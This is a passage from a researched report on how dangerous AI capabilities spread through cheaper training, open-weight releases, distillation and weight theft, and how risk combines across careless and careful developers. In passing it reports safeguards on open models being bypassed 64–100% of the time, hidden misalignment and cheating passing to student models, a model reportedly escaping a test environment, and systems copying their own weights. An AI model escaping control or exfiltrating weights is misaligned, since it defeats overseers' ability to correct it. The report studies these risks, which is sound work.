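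Scher's data are noisy. The minimum computing needed to reach one score appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year, while for another it fell only twofold. The extreme estimate starts from Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less, a gap too large to be a week's progress. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model had produced the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests and because newer models use more computing while they answer. But he agreed that threefold a year was too low for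 catch-up. For the following year, Scher forecast a twentyfold fall and the critic about thirteenfold.

Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives three- to sixtyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. Its author, who worked on the 2024 study, calls the evidence shoddy and describes one criticism of that study as potentially devastating. The study wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time.

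### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates also assume that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The 2024 study implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They judged from other research that the innovations they had not tested would multiply that gain by less than ten.

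They argue that most of the missing gain came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. The larger change by far was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which current language models use. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with a lot of computing power over small ones.

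If they are right, the cost of a capability may not fall at a steady rate. An imitator reproducing a giant training run starts at the scale where new methods save the most. As the cost comes down, the run gets smaller and later methods may save less, so the price could drop quickly at first and then level off before a hobbyist can afford it.

The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments used fewer than 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI points out that the main conclusion extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another possible explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because their budgets were growing. In that case, they might find methods suited to small budgets if they had reason to look.

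### A billion-dollar capability

Suppose that a dangerous capability first costs $1 billion to train. Hardware price-performance doubles every two years, so it multiplies by about 1.41 each year, and algorithms improve a-fold each year. After t years the same capability costs

$1 billion / (1.41 × a)^t

The table shows how soon this reaches $10 million, a sum that many companies and some universities could raise.

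| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the rate comes from | Cost after one year | Time until $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware alone | $707 million | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | $236 million | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | $118 million | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | $71 million | 1.7 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | $44 million | 1.5 years |
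| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | $12 million | 1.0 year |

Better algorithms account for most of the fall in cost. If only chips improved, the world would have more than a decade to prepare before $1 billion could buy the AI that $100 billion bought at the start. Even the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress cuts that to little more than three years, and researchers disagree about whether it would be three years or one.

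The example covers only the final training run, but developers first pay for many experiments, some of which fail. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final runs account for a minority of the computing developers buy for research and development. An imitator can skip most of the experiments if it knows which ones worked, but otherwise it may have to repeat them.

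### What slows imitators

Some of what a leading laboratory knows is tacit: people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. An experienced engineer may recognise early that a training run is going wrong and have a good idea why. Pilz and colleagues describe large training runs as a sophisticated engineering challenge, so owning enough chips does not guarantee a powerful model. For instance, spreading a run over more chips creates bottlenecks that leave some of them idle. A developer without engineers experienced in this work may pay for far more computing than it manages to use.

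The catch-up estimates probably understate this barrier, because Scher's method uses the most efficient developer at each level of AI ability, which is likely to be a highly skilled team. A typical company with the same budget would take longer, though the skilled teams that catch up sooner are not necessarily careful.

Leading developers also keep secret much of what they could write down. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Secrecy can extend to safety assessments, such as METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

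Good training data can be as hard to obtain as good methods. An Epoch AI author suspects that better data explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, specially written examples and practice tasks. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. An imitator without that money can instead train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took about 3% as much computing to train.

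Small developers also struggle to make discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Limited computing power therefore makes small developers dependent on the leaders for new methods, but it is much less of an obstacle to copying a method that a leader has already tested.

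After training a model, a developer still has to pay for the computing to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that spending 10 to 100 times more on training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. A developer who saves on training may therefore pay more to run the model, especially if it reasons at length before answering. Alibaba's smaller model, for example, cost more to run than the larger one it beat because it wrote much longer answers.

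But running costs are falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on a test drops five- to tenfold each year, counting all the text a model produces to reach it. Scher doubts that running costs will limit dangerous uses for long, citing research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that costs still matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do. A developer short of computing power could run fewer copies of a misaligned model, and for less time, but even one copy could misbehave.

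### What speeds them up

Published research lets an imitator skip expensive mistakes. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, but the rule called for too little data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the original experiments. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule, now known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it, and anyone who read the paper could use it for free. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the better rule cuts the computing large developers need by a factor of about 3.7, though they don't know how many had followed the old one.

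Imitators also benefit from knowing that a goal is achievable. The first developer to attempt a new capability may spend heavily on an approach that fails, and investors know this. Once somebody has succeeded, others can raise money more easily and focus on the approaches that seem to have worked, even if the leader publishes no details.

AI itself might speed up this fall in cost more than either. Finding a better training method is mostly intellectual work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers may automate such work relatively early and can use a new method in their next training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems find better methods for building AI, and the systems built with them do this research faster. If the loop were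 strong enough, AI could become extremely powerful without any new hardware.

Whether it is strong enough depends on the returns to research. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1. Epoch AI reports that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and the estimates may credit research with some gains that came from larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that better algorithms may bring little benefit until a developer has enough computing power to exploit them. Epoch AI's author leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. When METR looked at Anthropic in late 2026, it saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the following 12 months,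 though its view had changed several times during the work.

Faster research might not help imitators. If leaders kept their best research systems and the resulting methods private, they would pull further ahead. If they sold access to those systems, a small laboratory could rent some of the engineering skill it lacks and build dangerously capable AI sooner. The laboratory would still decide how much of that skill to use for testing what it had built.

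## How finished systems spread: release, distillation and theft

A developer that cannot afford to train a powerful model may still be able to get one that someone else trained. The owner may publish the weights, a competitor may train a new model on the original model's outputs, or someone may steal or leak the weights. The developer can then run and modify a system it could not have built and never had to understand.

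### What an open release gives away

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets all of the model's abilities and the habits it learned in training, including faults that nobody has found yet. They do not get the protections the developer can apply when the model runs on its own computers, which include monitoring use, blocking dangerous requests with separate filtering programs, banning customers, and repairing or withdrawing the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these protections require control over access. The published weights do include the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

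A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, because it can't delete the copies that other people have saved, passed on or altered. Suppose that six months after a release, someone discovers hidden misalignment of the kind Dubiński and colleagues produced, which appears only when a request resembles the bad training examples. A company with a closed model could replace it for every customer, but the developer of an open-weight model could only publish a warning and a corrected version. Careful users would switch to the new version, but careless ones might keep using the old one because they never heard of the problem.

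A licence helps only a little. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, and a company with a reputation and assets to lose has reason to respect its terms. But Moonshot cannot switch off the copies people already have. If Kimi K3 really did escape its British test environment, Moonshot cannot correct that behaviour in those copies either.

A release passes on only some of the developer's know-how. Moonshot published a technical report along with the weights, and others can learn methods from such reports. But they seldom describe every failed experiment, and they cannot replace a colleague who remembers that an earlier version behaved oddly.

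### How far behind open models are

Frontier developers have limited time to find a problem before anyone can run an equally capable system without their supervision. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of that time. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025. Seven points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or 8 points.

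Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured the lag separately for each major open-weight release. He counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the release of the open weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. He adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

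These figures measure how long ago the closed frontier stood where open models stand now, not how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. After a large jump by a closed model, the next open release could look only three months behind but be much weaker than the leader. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and suggests that Chinese models' lag may grow to nine months.

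The best open-weight models also need more hardware than most people own. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. So a hobbyist may have to wait longer than a company with a data centre, but not many years longer.

### Computer attack as a test case

General indexes combine abilities that may spread at different speeds. AISI used two methods to measure the lag for one dangerous ability, attacking computer systems. In one, models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones that suit a novice with some technical background to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which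 was five months older.

In the other method, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack by itself on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model that was seven months older. AISI concluded in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

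AISI trusts the network results less because it used only a few simulated networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan through. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities or assuming that open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

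The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A poor laboratory could make dozens of attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, though V4-Pro was a weaker attacker.

Kimi K3 is a sharper example of how overall rankings can mislead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, at its launch in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is programming the visible part of websites and apps. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that its hacking ability was well below that of the leading American models.

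ExploitBench, one of their tests, uses 41 real weaknesses in a part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack on each. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models.

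The two agencies call these results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. The simulated network also had no active defenders. A gap in percentage points doesn't convert directly into months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that the model was at least four months behind the closed frontier overall and guessed six. Raschka's general index gives a gap of about three months.

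Then the gap in hacking ability narrowed quickly. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic, where they work, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model with that ability five months earlier, and had restricted access so that defenders could repair software first. Fasano and colleagues do not claim that the two models are equally good. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Open models had therefore begun to follow the April jump, though they still lagged further behind in hacking than most estimates put them in general ability.

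Precautions spread more slowly than ability. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The comparison deserves some caution because it comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported a similar result from an evaluation of the earlier GLM-5.2, which was a few months behind the frontier in ability and far behind in safety. Weak safeguards against misuse do not prove that a model is misaligned, but they suggest that a developer can catch up in ability without catching up in safety work. Such a developer may also have neglected tests for accidents.

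### Testing a model before releasing it

Developers can't take back an open-weight model once they release it, so they have to judge beforehand what others could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Acting as a capable misuser might, the researchers fine-tuned the model to be as strong as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice contests.

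The altered versions still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk in both fields. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI counted these results in favour of releasing it.

This is a better test than checking only the version the developer intends to publish, because users will change that version. But the study concerned deliberate misuse. It did not estimate how often ordinary changes, such as a company fine-tuning gpt-oss on its own sales records, would produce a misaligned model by accident. OpenAI also could not test training methods that people would discover after the release, so a model that is safe to publish one year may be easier to strengthen the next.

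### How distillation works

A competitor can copy part of a model's ability even if the owner publishes nothing. A developer distilling a stronger model, the teacher, first prepares a large number of questions in the fields where the teacher excels. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the written reasoning if it can get it. Then it adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, so that the student becomes more likely to produce the same answers. If x is a question and y is the teacher's answer, training reduces

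L = −log p(y | x)

averaged over all the stored pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to y. L is zero when the student is certain to answer as the teacher did, and it rises as that answer becomes less likely. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use these grades as the score in reinforcement learning. At no point does the developer need the teacher's weights.

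Anthropic acknowledges that many companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but it objects to others secretly distilling its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

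Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of unrelated customers. Most of the laboratories' questions were about programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

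Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses and other data attached to the requests, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. The account relies largely on Anthropic's own records, and the company has an interest in the outcome because it competes with all three laboratories and supports export controls on chips. It argues that distillation explains much of the progress that critics cite as proof that the controls have failed. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as part of a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

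The American government has since made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation. China has denied the allegations, and Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

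### How much ability passes to the student

Early copies were less capable than they seemed. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In conversation, Alpaca resembled the OpenAI model. Later that year Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested models of this kind in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. People who compared the answers rated them about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the copied examples did not cover well, fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, which made their errors harder to notice.

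Later results were much stronger. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated with its own reasoning model, R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's answers, the model solved 47.0%. The student's starting point probably explains part of the difference from 2023, because Alibaba's model already had much of the mathematical knowledge it needed and R1's written reasoning taught it how to apply that knowledge.

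A rough calculation also suggests that distillation builds on ordinary training instead of replacing it. If an exchange with Claude contains 2,000 tokens, or fragments of words, then 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. A student model still needs that expensive first stage of training, unless the developer starts from an open-weight model that has had it. This fits thezvi's impression that Kimi K3, which he calls "somewhat distilled", is closer to the frontier in its later training than in its first stage.

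Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at general tasks than at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. The American models showed their full hacking ability in the joint evaluation only because the testers had switched such filters off. The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training for attacks. Even if filters do limit what a model learns through distillation, the example of GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can find another way to the same skill within months.

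A natural test of how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories may be under way. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and companies now hide more of their models' written reasoning. If distillation supplied much of the Chinese laboratories' progress, their lag should grow. But Tom's Hardware reports that the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so a longer lag alone would not show whether the defences or the chip rules caused it.

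### Whether alignment passes too

A student model learns from the behaviour it sees, so if the questions are nearly all about programming, it will see few cases in which the teacher refuses a dangerous request or admits failure. Anthropic says that models made through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. It reports no tests of the resulting models, but its monitoring and filters certainly do not transfer, because they are not part of the teacher's answers.

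A student can pick up good or bad habits from a teacher's answers if the answers display them often enough, as happened with cheating in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. Some traits can also pass through answers that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

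That effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so it is a smaller worry for a laboratory that copies a rival's model than for one that distils its own. Usually, the student keeps what it learned in earlier training and adds the teacher's manner. If its outputs explain in Claude's words why honesty matters, a laboratory with little time for testing may wrongly conclude that it has copied Claude's values along with its programming skill.

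The teacher's owner can close the accounts and make the next attempt more expensive, but it cannot remove what the student has learned. The student's developer could still withdraw the model, unless the weights have been published. Several of the laboratories that Anthropic accused do publish theirs, so part of a closed model's ability may end up in systems that nobody can withdraw.

### Theft and leaks

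A thief who takes the weights gets the same complete model that an open release would provide, and the owner may not know about the theft. The thief does not get the owner's monitoring and filters, and gets its private test results only by taking those as well. Theft is especially relevant to accidents because it can spread a model its developer had judged too dangerous to release. For example, a thief might value the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack without knowing why OpenAI had withdrawn it.

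Weights have already leaked, though not those of the strongest models. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not get every copy taken down. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. In both cases the weights leaked through people the developer had trusted with them, so when a developer shares weights with partners, keeping them secure also depends on the least careful partner.

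The most widely used scale for how well developers protect their model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of such an attacker |
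|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service in a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states in a top-priority operation | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

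RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for disloyal staff. It did not think any developer could reach the fifth level quickly or without government help. Serving customers also makes the weights harder to protect, because a company with millions of customers has to keep them on many networked computers, while the safest place for them is a computer with no network connection.

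Developers' own statements place them in the middle of this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That is close to RAND's third level. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended the fourth level only for models that could automate AI research. The companies set these targets for themselves, and an outside attack would test them better. The Hugging Face incident exposed weak security at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, but neither company is known to have lost frontier weights.

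Employees can also take information that is not in a model's weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was working with companies in China. Most departing staff take nothing unlawfully, but they keep their tacit knowledge. That knowledge may do some good, since an engineer who has seen a model misbehave can warn a new employer, who would get no such warning from a stolen file.

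RAND defined its attackers by their people, time and money, and AI is changing what attackers can achieve with those resources. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. That is a tenth of the budget RAND gave to a lone professional. Stealing weights takes many more steps than attacking a browser, and defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. But a developer that planned its security around how many skilled people a criminal group could hire may now face a group that gets some of that skill from a downloaded model.

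## Why the least careful developer may set the risk for everyone

As powerful models spread through release, copying and theft, more developers become able to cause a catastrophe, and they will probably differ more in how much care they take. An additional careless developer adds some risk, but whether that developer matters more than all the careful ones put together depends on how their risks combine.

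### Adding up separate risks

Let p_i be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe by accident over some period, such as ten years. Suppose the accidents are independent, so that knowing whether one developer has had an accident does not help predict whether another will. The chance that everyone avoids an accident is then the product of their separate chances of avoiding one, and the total risk is

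P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the developers together. If nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and one careless developer has a 20% chance, the total is about 27%.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| The nine careful developers halve their risks | 23.5% |
| The nine careful developers eliminate their risks | 20.0% |
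| The careless developer halves its risk | 17.8% |
| The careless developer stops work | 8.6% |

Halving the careless developer's risk would help more than making the other nine developers perfectly safe, because it would remove 20 percentage points of risk, compared with a total of nine for the others.

But with enough careful developers, halving all their risks would reduce the total more than halving the careless developer's. The difference would be slight with 24 careful developers at 1% each. With a hundred, the total risk would be about 71%. Halving the careless developer's risk would lower it to only 67%, while halving everyone else's would lower it to 52%. So the spread of AI could be dangerous even if every new developer were fairly careful.

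These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the chance that a particular developer will cause a catastrophe. Expert surveys usually estimate risk for the whole world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if the world carries on as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

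The formula also ignores what developers learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects it as a way to estimate the risk from many AI systems within one company, because staff who catch one system trying to copy its weights elsewhere would watch the others more closely. Separate companies can also learn from each other's near misses, but only if they hear about them, and a small firm can't warn others about a near miss it never noticed.

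### The weakest link

Accidents at different companies may not be independent, because the companies use similar methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the conditions under which safety techniques fail and warns that techniques that fail under the same conditions may all fail at once.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the only uncertainty is how hard alignment turns out to be. The difficulty is the same for every developer, and each developer's precautions are enough up to some level of difficulty. There is a 20% chance that the problem is too hard for the careless developer's precautions and a 1% chance that it is too hard for the careful developers' as well. Whenever a careful developer fails, the careless one fails too, so the total risk is 20%. The careful developers could eliminate their own risks without changing that total, but if the careless developer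 halved its risk, the total would fall to 10%.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The usual illustration is a low-lying island where each household maintains the sea wall along its own land, and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied things that benefit a whole community and compared three ways in which people's separate contributions can combine. If x_i is the contribution of person i, the amount X that the community gets may be

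- the sum of all the x_i,
- the smallest x_i (weakest link), or
- the largest x_i (best shot).

Alignment research is close to a best-shot problem, because if one laboratory finds and publishes a dependable method, nobody else has to discover it. Applying the method is closer to a weakest-link problem, because every developer of a dangerous system has to use it. Deliberate misuse is an especially clear weakest-link problem, since an attacker can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out.

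Assuming that accidents are independent works better when faults are particular to one developer, such as a configuration error or a few bad examples in its training data. The weakest-link rule works better when the same problem causes accidents at every developer whose precautions fall below some level. Real accidents probably have both kinds of cause, so the total risk in the example would be between 20% and 27%, with most of it due to the careless developer.

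Neither calculation is much use if, as Yudkowsky believes, care makes little difference. If each of the ten developers independently had a 90% chance of causing disaster, making any one of them twice as safe would leave the total risk at almost exactly 100%.

Hirshleifer's own conclusion was fairly hopeful. When only the sum counts, people do less than they should because others will make up some of the difference. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can make up for anyone else, and he found that people neglect the common good much less. The neglect was worst under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in the experiments they report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link result helped explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person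 doing their duty.

But people must realise that the outcome depends on them and care about it to a similar degree. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, each participant gains v if the shared system works, and each unit of effort costs them c. When these values differ among participants, the one with the lowest ratio of v to c determines how reliable the system is under the weakest-link rule.

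Suppose that x units of precaution leave a chance of failure of e^(−x), so that each unit removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Let c be the cost of a unit and v the developer's own loss if it fails. A developer deciding only for itself will add precautions until one more unit costs as much as the expected loss it prevents. At that point v·e^(−x) = c, so the remaining risk is c/v. A developer that would lose 100 times the cost of a unit accepts a 1% risk. One that would lose only five times that cost accepts a 20% risk, and everyone else is exposed to it. The loss v includes harm to other people only if the developer cares about them.

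Varian also found that under the weakest-link rule, adding people doesn't change reliability if everyone is alike but lowers it if they differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort unusually burdensome. Suppose that 5% of potential developers are dangerously careless. The chance that a group includes at least one of them is 14% for a group of three, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. As AI spreads to more developers, the least careful of them is therefore likely to be less careful, even if the average developer is as careful as before.

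### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all developers are equally careful and well-meaning, any one of them may misjudge a decision and do something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives an example from Australia. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

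Suppose several developers have similar models, and each is deciding whether to publish its model's weights. All of them want what is best for the world, but none knows V, the true value of publishing. Each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

If V is −1, publishing is a mistake, and a developer makes it only when its error is greater than 1. That happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of n developers publishes is

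P = 1 − Φ(1)^n

where Φ(1), about 0.84, is the chance that an error is less than 1. For five developers P is 58%, and for ten it is 82%. No one in this group is selfish, reckless or biased towards publishing.

This happens because the developer with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the step is taken. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. The highest of ten estimates is too high by about 1.54 on average, enough to make a step worth −1 look worth +0.54. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much.

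How much the least careful developer matters depends on how bad the step is. If a careless developer whose errors are twice as large replaced one of the ten, that developer would publish 31% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the ten publishes would rise only from 82% to 85%, because someone among the other nine would probably have published anyway. If V is −3, the chance that any of ten good judges publishes is only 1.3%, but it jumps to 17% if one of them makes errors three times as large. So the worst judge matters most when competent people would see that the step is a mistake. When they could disagree about it, the risk depends mostly on how many developers there are.

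The unilateralist's curse does more harm when nobody can undo the step, as with publishing a model's weights. The reverse problem arises when a plan needs everyone's consent, because one participant who badly underestimates its value can block it even if it is worth carrying out. An agreement to delay a dangerous kind of model could fail this way.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Under this principle, they should become less willing to do either alone, to the point where the group would no longer be expected to act too often or too rarely.

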